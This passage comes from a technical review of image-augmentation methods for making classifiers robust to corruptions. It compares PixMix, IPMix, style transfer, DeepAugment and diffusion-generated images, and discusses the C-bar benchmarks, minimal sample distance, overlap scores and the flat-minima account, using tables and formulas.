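| Copies, colour fractals and feature visualizations | 30.5 | 8.1 |
| Colour fractals and feature visualizations only | 31.1 | 6.0 |

PixMix lowers the error by 19.5 points, 15.9 of which come from mixing an image with its own altered copies. Adding fractals and feature visualizations together brings the remaining 3.6 points, while adding ordinary photographs brings no further reduction. The outside pictures matter more for calibration, where they cut calibration error from 15.5% to 8.1%.

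Feature visualizations come from networks trained on photographs, so they might pass on some of what those networks learned. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this by using only visualizations from a ResNet trained on ImageNet, which had the same architecture and training data as the network under test. The mCE was 64.3, slightly better than with the full set, which suggests that transferred knowledge does not explain the benefit.

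The effect of outside pictures also depends on how a method uses them. Outlier Exposure, an earlier technique for detecting anomalies, trains a network to be uncertain about unrelated images instead of blending them into the training images. It has the best anomaly detection score on CIFAR-10, 98.4, but misclassifies 25.1% of corrupted images, only slightly fewer than the standard network.

### IPMix

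In *IPMix*, Huang, Bao and colleagues (2023) set out to combine whole-image operations, patches and pixel mixing. Simply stacking existing methods failed, as adding Mixup and CutMix after AugMix raised the error on CIFAR-100-C from 33.3% to 50.1%, no better than standard augmentation.

IPMix keeps AugMix's structure of three chains, random weights and a final blend with the original, and it leaves the label unchanged. Each chain either applies ordinary operations or mixes in a fractal or an altered copy of the image. The mixing covers the whole picture or only a patch, which can be a square or a long thin strip. It combines the two pictures by adding them, multiplying them or taking random pixels from each.

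The CIFAR error rates on clean and C images in the table are means over four networks, and the ImageNet rows are for ResNet-50.

| | Standard | AugMix | PixMix | IPMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error, CIFAR-10 (%) | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Clean error, CIFAR-100 (%) | 21.1 | 20.8 | 20.1 | 19.2 |
| Error, CIFAR-10-C (%) | 25.8 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 8.2 |
| Error, CIFAR-100-C (%) | 50.0 | 33.4 | 30.3 | 28.3 |
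| Error, CIFAR-10-C-bar (%) | 26.4 | 19.3 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Error, CIFAR-100-C-bar (%) | 52.0 | 41.0 | 36.7 | 36.0 |
| Clean error, ImageNet (%) | 23.9 | 22.6 | 22.4 | 22.2 |
| mCE, ImageNet-C | 78.6 | 68.5 | 65.4 | 63.0 |
| Error, ImageNet-C-bar (%) | 60.2 | 54.3 | 47.1 | 47.9 |
| Error, ImageNet-R (%) | 64.0 | 61.8 | 59.8 | 57.4 |
| Mean flip rate, ImageNet-P | 57.7 | 52.3 | 50.8 | 48.5 |
| RMS calibration error, ImageNet-C (%) | 12.0 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 7.1 |

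IPMix does slightly better than PixMix in every row except ImageNet-C-bar. On CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet-40-4 trained with IPMix has a flip probability of 1.3%, an RMS calibration error of 2.3% and an error under attack of 74.4%. The error under attack depends heavily on the network, since the same attack succeeds on 93.2% of images with a ResNeXt.

Two details weaken the comparison. Huang and colleagues state that their operations do not overlap with the ImageNet-C corruptions, but they give brightness as an example, and brightness is one of those 15 corruptions. They also report an mCE of 76.5 for Mixup and 73.1 for Cutout, almost the reverse of the PixMix paper's 72.7 and 76.9. Swapped entries would explain this, though the training set-ups also differ.

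The choice of outside picture matters less in IPMix than in PixMix. IPMix's error on CIFAR-100-C stayed between 28.4% and 29.2% with six mixing sets. Removing the ordinary operations raised the error from 28.6% to 34%, and removing whole-picture mixing raised it to 33%.

Huang and colleagues also trained a small vision transformer from scratch on CIFAR-100. PixMix raised its error on clean images from 40.1% to 48.7% and lowered its error on corrupted images only from 56.3% to 54.3%. The clean and corrupted errors were 35.3% and 42.4% with AugMix, and 32.6% and 39.6% with IPMix. PixMix's results on clean images with ResNets therefore do not extend to every architecture, although this transformer is too inaccurate for practical use.

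### Stylized-ImageNet

Style transfer redraws a photograph in the style of another image, usually a painting. A frog keeps its outline, but its skin may turn into brushstrokes. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues introduced Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of the ImageNet training set stylised in this way. Its textures are random and don't indicate the class, so a network trained on it has to learn the shapes of objects. This should make the network more robust to corruptions such as noise and pixelation, which damage texture more than shape.

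In the AugMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on original and stylised photographs together, with and without AugMix.

| ResNet-50 | Clean error (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 23.9 | 80.6 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 27.2 | 73.3 |
| AugMix | 22.4 | 68.4 |
| AugMix and Stylized-ImageNet | 25.2 | 64.9 |

The AugMix paper's text gives an mCE of 64.1 for AugMix with stylised images, but the 15 corruption errors in its table average 64.9. Adding stylised images lowers AugMix's mCE by 3.5 points and raises its clean error by 2.8 points. The images help most on snow (75 to 66) and pixelation (69 to 60), but they make zoom blur worse (66 to 72).

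The loss of clean accuracy depends on how the network is trained. Stylised images lower the mCE by 7.3 points both here and in the PixMix paper, but the clean error rises by only 1.5 points in the PixMix paper, compared with 3.3 here. The PixMix networks started from a pretrained ResNet-50, which had already learned from ordinary textures.

### DeepAugment

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues introduced DeepAugment, which distorts images by passing them through a damaged neural network. It uses two image-to-image networks: one compresses and reconstructs images, and the other increases their resolution. As a photograph passes through either network, the method randomly damages the network's weights and internal signals, for example by setting some to zero, reversing their sign or blurring them. The output still shows the object, but with odd colours, smears and textures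 that are hard to produce by a fixed rule. Each network produces a distorted copy of the whole training set, and the classifier trains on both copies and the clean photographs.

On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, DeepAugment lowered clean error from 7.9% to 7.5%, while style transfer raised it to 8.9%. DeepAugment also reduced errors on real renditions of objects, especially when combined with AugMix. The PixMix paper tested only the resolution-increasing half of DeepAugment, which had an mCE of 65.4, compared with 78.2 for standard augmentation and 65.8 for PixMix. The paper lists this half among the noise-based methods, whose training images can resemble the noise in ImageNet-C. On the C-bar corruptions, it no longer beats PixMix.

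### Stylised pictures from a generative model

Generative models can supply new training images. Most current ones are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. Their pictures are already common in adversarial training, where they bring substantial gains, as Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) note in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. Their effect on corruption robustness has received less attention. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) tested generated pictures combined with style transfer. They suspected that generated pictures have good shapes but slightly wrong textures, and that style transfer would remove the texture flaw.

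The training method uses one million ready-made pictures from a diffusion model for each dataset. Each epoch has as many images as the original training set, but about half of them are generated. The method then repaints a random share of the originals and a larger share of the generated pictures in the style of one of 1,000 paintings.

For the repainting, a pretrained network converts the photograph and the painting into features, which record how strongly each kind of pattern appears at each position. In each feature channel, the method gives the photograph's features $c$ the mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ of the painting's features $s$:

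$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(c,s)=\sigma(s)\,\frac{c-\mu(c)}{\sigma(c)}+\mu(s).$$

Suppose a channel has values 2 and 6 at two positions, with mean 4 and spread 2, and the same channel in the painting has mean 10 and spread 1. The new values are 9 and 11. The second position still has the higher value, so the layout is kept, but the mean and spread now match the painting's. A second network turns the features back into a picture. For generated pictures, the method also blends the old and new features in random proportions, so some pictures are only lightly repainted.

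A low Fréchet inception distance (FID), the usual measure of quality for generated pictures, is a poor guide to which pictures are useful for training. FID compares the feature statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. For CIFAR-100, repainting every generated picture raises the FID from 3.3 to 41.1. Yet when generated pictures made up 70% of the training data, accuracy on clean and corrupted images was highest with 40 to 50% of them repainted, at an FID of about 10 to 13.

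Siedel and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet-28-4 with every combination of generated pictures, style transfer and TrivialAugment to separate the effect of each. The corruption scores here include the four extra corruptions.

| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet | TinyImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 77.4 | 48.8 | 62.0 | 24.6 |
| Generated pictures | 80.3 | 52.0 | 73.4 | 33.7 |
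| Style transfer | 78.9 | 62.3 | 64.2 | 34.8 |
| TrivialAugment | 81.9 | 65.9 | 68.0 | 39.4 |
| Generated pictures and style transfer | 81.3 | 63.7 | 73.1 | 39.2 |
| Generated pictures and TrivialAugment | 82.3 | 67.1 | 73.7 | 45.6 |
| Style transfer and TrivialAugment | 82.1 | 70.1 | 68.1 | 44.4 |
| All three | 82.4 | 71.6 | 73.1 | 48.0 |

Adding generated pictures to the other two methods gains only 1.5 points on CIFAR-100-C, but 3.6 points on TinyImageNet-C, along with 5.0 points of clean accuracy. Part of the larger gain on TinyImageNet probably comes from extra data. The generator was trained on ImageNet, which has more than ten times as many photographs, so its pictures carry information that the other networks never received.

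Siedel and colleagues describe generated pictures and style transfer as complementary, and the CIFAR-100-C results largely support this. Without TrivialAugment, style transfer adds about 13 points for a network trained on only the original images and about 12 for one also trained on generated pictures. The benefits overlap more on TinyImageNet-C, where the corresponding gains are 10.2 and 5.5 points.

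The main comparison uses the usual 15 corruptions and the C-bar sets, and reports the best of three runs. The "combined method" uses all three ingredients. Random erasing is similar to Cutout. The noise excludes the noise types in the test sets. NoisyMix (2024) adds noise and Mixup inside the network and combines them with AugMix and its consistency loss.

| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C-bar | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-100-C-bar | TinyImageNet-C | TinyImageNet-C-bar |
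|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 71.6 | 70.5 | 48.1 | 46.7 | 24.7 | 31.0 |
| Mixup and CutMix | 74.6 | 80.3 | 53.0 | 58.1 | 30.3 | 38.2 |
| AugMix | 86.6 | 82.5 | 63.0 | 58.3 | 36.1 | 34.0 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 88.7 | 83.8 | 63.4 | 57.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 |
| TrivialAugment, erasing and noise | 91.7 | 86.1 | 71.2 | 61.3 | 40.3 | 38.9 |
| NoisyMix | 92.4 | – | 72.4 | – | 40.9 | – |
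| Combined method | 91.4 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 61.6 | 49.3 | 44.7 |
| Combined method, erasing and noise | 92.4 | 86.5 | 72.9 | 62.7 | 48.4 | 43.3 |

On the CIFAR sets, TrivialAugment with erasing and noise does as well as the combined method, and it needs no generator or paintings. With erasing and noise added, the combined method leads by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10-C and 1.7 on CIFAR-100-C. The combined method has a clear advantage on TinyImageNet-C, where it leads by nine points.

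Training for 600 epochs instead of 300 raised the best scores to 93.5% on CIFAR-10-C, 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C and 50.2% on TinyImageNet-C (the abstract gives 50.9%). NoisyMix reached 92.8%, 72.8% and 41.3% with the same number of epochs. On the C-bar sets, the longer runs reached 88.4%, 64.3% and 45.9%.

Adding Mixup and CutMix together lowered the combined method's accuracy by 2.5 points on CIFAR-100-C and 2.7 on TinyImageNet-C. This is another case where label mixing helps alone but not when added to strong augmentation. Adding AugMix's consistency loss made little difference on CIFAR-10-C and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points on TinyImageNet-C.

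The combined method also improved an ImageNet-pretrained vision transformer (ViT-B/16), which Siedel and colleagues fine-tuned on TinyImageNet for 20 epochs. Clean accuracy rose slightly, and accuracy under corruption rose from 54.6% to 62.0%, compared with 57.7% for TrivialAugment with erasing and noise. However, style transfer makes each training epoch about 2.7 times as long.

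## Whether gains carry over to unfamiliar corruptions

The benchmark's rules allow training images that resemble the test corruptions, as AugMix's blends and PRIME's colour changes do. If this resemblance explains the high scores, the gains may shrink on corruptions that look different.

In a small first experiment on CIFAR-10, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained each network with a single kind of transformation, overlaying several randomly transformed copies of the image as AugMix does. They tested the networks on motion blur, which was not among the transformations. Networks trained with shifts, shears or rotations clearly outperformed the standard network, while colour changes such as posterizing and solarizing brought no gain. The likely reason is that several slightly shifted copies of a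 frog, laid over one another, look much like a frog in motion, so training had included images similar to motion-blurred ones.

### Minimal sample distance

To measure resemblance, Mintun and colleagues describe each transformation by its effect on a network's features, the signals in the last hidden layer. They use a network trained with standard augmentation only. If $\hat f(x)$ is the list of features for image $x$, a transformation $t$ has the description

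$$f(t)=\mathbb E_x\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big],$$

which is the average change in the features over 100 training images. Two transformations count as similar if they change the features in similar ways, even if they alter individual pixels quite differently.

An augmentation method produces many different transformations, and their average is a poor guide to what a network learns. Mintun and colleagues showed this by training on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and testing on impulse noise. As they reduced the share of impulse noise, the average of the mixture moved steadily away from it, but the error stayed low until the share was almost zero. Rare examples were enough. Their measure, minimal sample distance (MSD), therefore uses only the closest transformation in a large sample:

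$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}(p_a,p_c)=\min_{a\in\mathbb A\sim p_a}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb E_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)]\big\|.$$

Here $p_a$ is the augmentation method, $\mathbb A$ is a sample of 100,000 transformations from it, and $p_c$ is the corruption, whose features are averaged over 100 random versions. Suppose there is only one feature, and a corruption raises it by 3. An augmentation method raises it by 2.8 half the time and lowers it by 2.8 otherwise. The method's average effect is zero, which is 3 away from the corruption, but its MSD is only 0.2 because MSD uses the closest sampled transformation.

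The main test used AugMix's nine operations, five geometric and four that change colours or tones. The researchers trained a Wide ResNet-40-2 with each of the 512 possible subsets as its augmentation scheme. For each CIFAR-10-C corruption, they compared the schemes' MSDs with the networks' errors. The rank correlation, which is 1 when both measures put the schemes in the same order, exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions and was highest for impulse noise (0.90) and motion blur (0.86).

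The three exceptions were pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). Mintun and colleagues suggest that brightness varies too much between photographs for the features to represent it well. The networks' error rates on brightness also differed by only about two percentage points, so there was little variation to predict.

Larger sets of operations could lower both MSD and error just by being more varied, so the correlations alone do not prove that resemblance matters. The effects of single operations are better evidence. Solarizing and impulse noise both add bright pixels to an image, and schemes with solarizing were much closer to impulse noise but hardly closer to motion blur. Schemes with horizontal shifts showed the opposite pattern.

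Published methods mostly followed the same trend. Patch Gaussian was close to the noise corruptions and to glass blur, which randomly swaps nearby pixels. AutoAugment was close to contrast and defocus blur, which resemble operations in its full policy. However, AutoAugment's distance from fog did not predict the network's error.

### Selecting the C-bar corruptions

Mintun and colleagues then built test sets of corruptions that look unlike the original ones. They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online, each at ten severities, and kept the pictures recognisable to people. From these they assembled 100,000 candidate sets of ten corruptions, each at five severities. They considered a set only if a standard network's average error on it was within one percentage point of its error on the original benchmark. Without this condition, they would have tended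 to select the most destructive corruptions.

They scored each candidate by its distance from the original benchmark:

$$d(\mathbb C_{\text{new}},\mathbb C_{\text{old}})=\mathbb E_{c\sim\mathbb C_{\text{new}}}\Big[\min_{c'\in\mathbb C_{\text{old}}}\big\|\bar f(c)-\bar f(c')\big\|\Big],$$

where $\bar f(c)$ is the average feature change for a corruption at one severity. The minimum means that a new corruption scores well only if it is far from every old one. The ten corruptions that contributed most to this distance, averaged over repeated searches, became CIFAR-10-C-bar. A separate search with a ResNet-50 produced ImageNet-C-bar.

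The researchers selected the corruptions using only networks trained with standard augmentation, and they fixed the procedure before looking at results for other methods, so they did not pick corruptions because AugMix or Patch Gaussian failed on them. Both sets contain blue noise, brown noise, a checkerboard and two kinds of sparkles. The CIFAR set adds circular motion blur, lines, ripples, a pinch-and-twirl distortion and chromatic aberration, a lens fault that shifts the colour channels apart. The ImageNet set adds plasma and Perlin noise, two wave patterns and caustic refraction, which distorts a picture like rippling water.

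### How much of the gain remains

The table gives average errors for ResNet-50, with all corruptions applied in memory. The share kept is the reduction in error on ImageNet-C-bar divided by the reduction on ImageNet-C. AugMix, for example, lowers the error by 8.9 points on ImageNet-C and 5.3 on ImageNet-C-bar, so it keeps 60% of its gain. The last column gives the share kept when blue noise is excluded.

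| ResNet-50 | Error, ImageNet-C (%) | Error, ImageNet-C-bar (%) | Share kept (%) | Share kept without blue noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65 | 21 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 33 | 11 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 12 | 4 |
| ANT, 3 by 3 | 48.8 | 53.9 | 41 | 6 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60 | 34 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 58 | 38 |
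| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55 | 39 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform equally well on ImageNet-C, but on unfamiliar corruptions Patch Gaussian keeps only about 12% of its gain, while AugMix keeps about 60%. Patch Gaussian beats AutoAugment by almost six points on ImageNet-C but does worse than AutoAugment on the unfamiliar corruptions. The figures for ANT and DeepAugment are less certain because each comes from a single network that was released with an earlier paper and trained differently from the baseline.

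Blue noise should be considered separately because it may not be an unfamiliar corruption. Mintun and colleagues note that it is conceptually similar to impulse noise and that its large distance may be a failure of their measure. Every method improves on it substantially. Excluding it after seeing the results is a harsh test, since it removes the corruption on which the methods do best, but the order of the main results does not change. AugMix and DeepAugment keep more than a third of their gains, while the two noise-based methods keep almost none of theirs.

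On CIFAR-10, the methods keep more:

| Wide ResNet-40-2 | Error, CIFAR-10-C (%) | Error, CIFAR-10-C-bar (%) | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 27.0 | 27.1 | – |
| AutoAugment | 19.4 | 21.0 | 80 |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0 | 23.8 | 33 |
| AugMix | 11.1 | 16.0 | 70 |

The paper's main table lists a 5.9-point increase in AugMix's error on CIFAR, but the difference between the table's columns is 4.9 points, which matches the appendix. The later PixMix comparison supports the CIFAR result, since AugMix kept 71% of its gain there with a wider network.

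Some robust networks make fewer errors on the new corruptions than on the original ones. Mintun and colleagues tested five networks whose robustness does not come mainly from augmentation. From ImageNet-C to ImageNet-C-bar, error fell for a small vision transformer (44.5% to 41.1%), ResNeSt-50 (44.4% to 41.6%) and EfficientNet-B0 (55.7% to 53.4%). It rose from 38.1% to 39.2% for a large ResNeXt trained with weak supervision, and barely changed (52.1% to 52.2%) for Noisy Student, a version of EfficientNet trained partly on another network's labels. These networks are imperfect controls because they differ from ResNet-50 in design and training, and Noisy Student also uses augmentation. However, none of their error rates rose as much as those of AugMix (3.2 points) or Patch Gaussian (7.3 points).

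### Results on single corruptions

| Error, ImageNet-C-bar (%) | Standard | AutoAugment | Patch Gaussian | AugMix | DeepAugment and AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue noise | 68.6 | 54.8 | 60.3 | 43.2 | 34.9 |
| Single-frequency waves | 79.0 | 78.8 | 76.7 | 67.4 | 48.0 |
| Concentric waves | 84.7 | 86.5 | 82.1 | 76.3 | 69.7 |
| Caustic refraction | 42.8 | 43.8 | 42.1 | 39.2 | 39.8 |
| Checkerboard | 49.4 | 43.8 | 48.5 | 46.1 | 49.8 |
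| Perlin noise | 34.3 | 33.8 | 34.6 | 32.4 | 30.6 |
| Brown noise | 37.5 | 34.5 | 38.9 | 38.8 | 35.2 |
| Plasma noise | 71.7 | 68.3 | 74.1 | 72.2 | 67.9 |
| Sparkles | 32.4 | 36.1 | 32.1 | 32.3 | 32.9 |
| Inverse sparkles | 76.7 | 77.1 | 76.5 | 76.4 | 74.3 |

No method reduces the error on inverse sparkles by much. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix cuts the error on single-frequency waves by 31 points but the error on inverse sparkles by only about two. On ordinary sparkles, AutoAugment raises the error by almost four points.

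AutoAugment does best on the checkerboard. Mintun and colleagues suggest this is because its geometric operations leave empty areas in the picture, much as the checkerboard hides parts of it. The results therefore depend heavily on which ten corruptions were chosen. Without blue noise and the checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would score 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the standard network's 57.4%, and AugMix would score 54.3%.

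Patch Gaussian's worst result on CIFAR-10-C-bar is on chromatic aberration, where it raises the error from 42.9% to 59.5%, while AugMix lowers it to 19.2%. Patch Gaussian cuts the error on blue noise from 42.9% to 9.0%, which accounts for all of its average gain on the dataset. Over the other nine corruptions, its average error is 25.5%, compared with 25.4% for standard augmentation.

The frequency account helps explain the results on noise. Blue noise is mostly fine-grained, while brown, plasma and Perlin noise form broad, smooth patches. Both noise-based methods, Patch Gaussian and ANT, lower error on blue noise but raise it on the other three, just as training on noise often raises error on fog.

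### Breadth and partial transfer

The methods that keep most of their gains on unfamiliar corruptions draw on a wide range of transformations. Mintun and colleagues argue that a broad method is more likely to occasionally produce images that resemble a new corruption. Breadth helps only if these occasional examples are enough and the irrelevant ones do little harm.

Researchers drew 100,000 of AugMix's random transformations and trained networks on fixed subsets of them, without the consistency loss. About 1,000 random transformations gave the same accuracy on CIFAR-10-C as the full method, which would use about five million during training. When the researchers chose the transformations closest to the test corruptions, about 100 were enough to beat the full method, but only by about one percentage point. Choosing the most distant ones lowered accuracy by about five points. Leaving out helpful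 transformations therefore reduces accuracy much more than mixing them with many irrelevant ones.

Modas and colleagues also conclude from their experiments with PRIME that diversity among the basic transformations is essential, and argue that AugMix has too little of it. Later results on the C-bar sets are also encouraging. PixMix kept its lead on ImageNet-C-bar, and Siedel and colleagues found that combining generated images, style transfer and TrivialAugment preserved 79% of the CIFAR-10-C gain on the C-bar set.

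PixMix may also have done well because its fractals made some of the C-bar corruptions familiar to the network. Plasma noise, for example, is itself a fractal pattern. Mintun and colleagues selected the C-bar corruptions to be far from the 15 old ones, but they may still be close to the training images of some later methods. Anyone using C-bar to test a new method should measure how far the corruptions are from that method's training images.

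*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) cites the 2021 results as evidence that augmentation can over-fit to specific types of corruption. That describes Patch Gaussian well and AugMix less so, since AugMix loses part of its advantage but still beats the standard network by more than five points.

Mintun and colleagues treat the augmentations as a training set and the corruptions as a test set. Both sets are tiny, with around ten basic transformations and 15 corruptions. Ordinary machine-learning practice would be to tune on one group of corruptions and keep a different-looking group for the final test. The four extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C do not provide this separation because they closely resemble the main 15.

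### Corruptions that overlap

A benchmark average can also mislead when several of its corruptions test nearly the same ability. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measured this directly by training on one corruption and testing on another. They define a network's robustness to corruption $c$ as its accuracy on corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones, $R_c=A_c/A_{\text{clean}}$. For corruptions $c_1$ and $c_2$, they train network $m_1$ with the first, network $m_2$ with the second, and a standard network with neither. The overlap score is

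$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\;\frac12\left(\frac{R^{m_1}_{c_2}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_2}}{R^{m_2}_{c_2}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_2}}+\frac{R^{m_2}_{c_1}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_1}}{R^{m_1}_{c_1}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_1}}\right)\right\}.$$

Each fraction divides the gain from training on the other corruption by the gain from training on the tested one. Suppose the standard network has a robustness of 0.5 on both corruptions, and training on either raises it to 0.9 on that corruption. If training on the first also raises robustness on the second to 0.7, the fraction for the second is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. If training on the second raises robustness on the first only to 0.6, the fraction for the first is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. The overlap score is the average of the two fractions, about 0.38, while identical corruptions would score 1.

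Laugros and colleagues computed the scores for all pairs of ImageNet-C corruptions on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, keeping half of each training batch clean. ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 gave very similar results. The three noises overlapped strongly. Noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression all damage texture, and they overlapped substantially with one another.

The researchers then divided the benchmark into the eight corruptions that overlap most (the noises, the blurs and pixelation) and the other seven. They also looked for corruptions that overlap with none of the 15 and found two. "Border" replaces the edges of the picture with a single shade, and "obstruction" does the same to a square at a random position. The table gives the corruption errors of ResNet-50 networks relative to AlexNet's.

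| Mean corruption error | Eight overlapping corruptions | Other seven | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT, 3 by 3 | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All four methods improve more on the overlapping group. For ANT, these eight corruptions account for about 83% of the total improvement but make up 53% of the benchmark. Three methods do worse than the standard network on border and obstruction. The fourth, AugMix, does slightly better on border and equally well on obstruction, perhaps because its rotations and shifts leave blank strips at the edges of training images.

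Methods could rank differently on another benchmark. Cutout, for example, brings no consistent gain on CIFAR-10-C, but it would probably rank much higher on a benchmark with several corruptions like obstruction, which is almost the same as Cutout. Laugros and colleagues propose adding a corruption to a benchmark only if it overlaps with none of the existing ones, which would stop one family of corruptions from dominating the average.

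The overlap score cannot go below zero, so it is zero both when two corruptions have no effect on each other and when training on one makes a model perform worse on the other. The second case can occur with noise and fog.

### The flat-minima account

According to a more recent theory, augmentation can help with any change in the test images, whether or not the training images resemble it. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, base this theory on how a network's loss responds to small changes in its weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, and the solution is called a flat minimum if the loss stays low when the weights change slightly, or a sharp minimum if it rises quickly.

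Changing a network's input can have the same effect as changing its weights. If a model multiplies its input by a single weight of 2, an input of 3 gives 6. Raising either the input to 3.3 or the weight to 2.2 gives 6.6. Yoo and Yoon extend this to deep networks by treating their response to small changes as approximately linear. If augmentation produces every possible change to each image within a small radius $\gamma$, and the network fits them all, its loss must also stay low for a range of nearby weights, which makes the minimum flatter.

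They combine this with an earlier result on flat minima to bound the error on a new distribution of images:

$$\mathcal E_{\mathcal T}<\hat{\mathcal E}_{\text{aug}}+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Div}(\mathcal D,\mathcal T)+B.$$

$\mathcal E_{\mathcal T}$ is the expected loss on the new images and $\hat{\mathcal E}_{\text{aug}}$ is the loss on the augmented training images. $\mathrm{Div}(\mathcal D,\mathcal T)$ measures the difference between the original and new distributions, and $B$ shrinks as $\gamma$ grows. The formula has no term for how closely the augmentations resemble the new images.

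The bound is not very informative for strong corruptions. Half of $\mathrm{Div}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of images. A simple program can distinguish very noisy photographs from clean ones almost perfectly, so this term is close to 1 and the bound allows an error rate of nearly 100% whatever augmentation is used.

Yoo and Yoon also tested the idea by measuring how often each method produces images close to the original. The table gives the share of images within a distance of 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and 50 on ImageNet, and the average errors of a Wide ResNet-40-2 and a ResNet-18.

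| | Standard | AugMix | RandAugment | PixMix | DeepAugment | Style transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images near the original, CIFAR-100 (%) | – | 9.9 | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Error, CIFAR-100-C (%) | 59.1 | 42.6 | 46.6 | 35.1 | 62.3 | 70.9 |
| Images near the original, ImageNet (%) | – | 3.2 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| Error, ImageNet-C (%) | 69.4 | 69.3 | 66.9 | 61.5 | 56.7 | 75.5 |

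DeepAugment is the best evidence for the theory. On CIFAR-100 it produces almost no images near the original and raises the error, while on ImageNet it produces many and has the lowest error. But it also lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 64.8% to 49.3%, so it may simply damage small images too much.

Results for the other methods do not support the claim that more images near the original bring a larger gain. On CIFAR-100, PixMix produces far fewer such images than AugMix but has a lower error. On ImageNet, AugMix produces the most but lowers the error by only 0.03 points, though that result comes from a single run and is far below AugMix's gain in other papers. The flatness of the minimum does not reliably predict the gain either. By one of Yoo and Yoon's three measures, DeepAugment found the flattest minimum on CIFAR-100, even though it failed there.

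Their C-bar results cannot settle whether the gains carry over to unfamiliar corruptions. They report an error of 1.7% for AugMix on CIFAR-10-C-bar, lower than the same network's 4.4% on clean images and far below the 16.0% that Mintun and colleagues measured. Corrupting images should not make them easier to classify, so the evaluation is probably faulty.

### Different predictions

The similarity account predicts that a method will help with some new corruptions and not others, depending on what its training images look like, while the flat-minima account predicts a general benefit. AugMix's results on ImageNet-C-bar range from a 25-point improvement on blue noise to almost none on either kind of sparkles, which fits the similarity account better. The change in ranking between Patch Gaussian and AutoAugment also fits it better. A bound on the error allows some corruptions to improve more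 than others, but the flat-minima account does not predict which ones.

Gaussian augmentation is a better test of the theory than AugMix. Gaussian noise with a strength that varies from zero upwards produces every small alteration of an image, as the theorem requires. AugMix does not, because it has only a few adjustable strengths and weights, while even a CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values. Under the theory, Gaussian noise should therefore do better, but the CIFAR-10 network that Yin and colleagues trained with noise lost 18 points of accuracy on fog.

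The experiment with subsets of AugMix also counts against the theorem's condition. A hundred fixed transformations cannot fill the space around a photograph, but they worked better than millions of random ones when they resembled the test corruptions. Flatter minima may add some general robustness, but they are not needed to explain this result.

The overlap score measures whether training on one corruption helps with another, whatever the reason, while MSD can only predict transfer between transformations that have similar effects on a network's features. For example, noise adds grain and pixelation removes detail, so they look different, but training on noise helps with both. Mintun and colleagues accept that a corruption's frequencies can affect the error independently of its appearance. MSD is easier to use on a new corruption because it doesn't require training a network on that corruption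 first, but the overlap score can reveal connections that are hard to see in the images.

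## Real photographs and models pretrained on web images

The C-bar corruptions look different from those in ImageNet-C, but software produces both. A classifier in use has to handle photographs blurred by a real lens or obscured by real weather, and these may also differ from the training set in scene, viewpoint or style. In 2020, two research groups tested whether gains on computer-made corruptions predict gains on unaltered photographs, and they reached opposite conclusions.

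### Correcting for clean accuracy

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet networks on seven test sets of unmodified images. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs collected in the same way as the original test set. ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes, and ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 got them wrong. The other four sets come from two collections of video frames, which are each scored once on single frames and once on the worst frame among close neighbours.

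A network with higher clean accuracy usually does better on new photographs too. To separate this from robustness, the researchers defined effective robustness as

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big),$$

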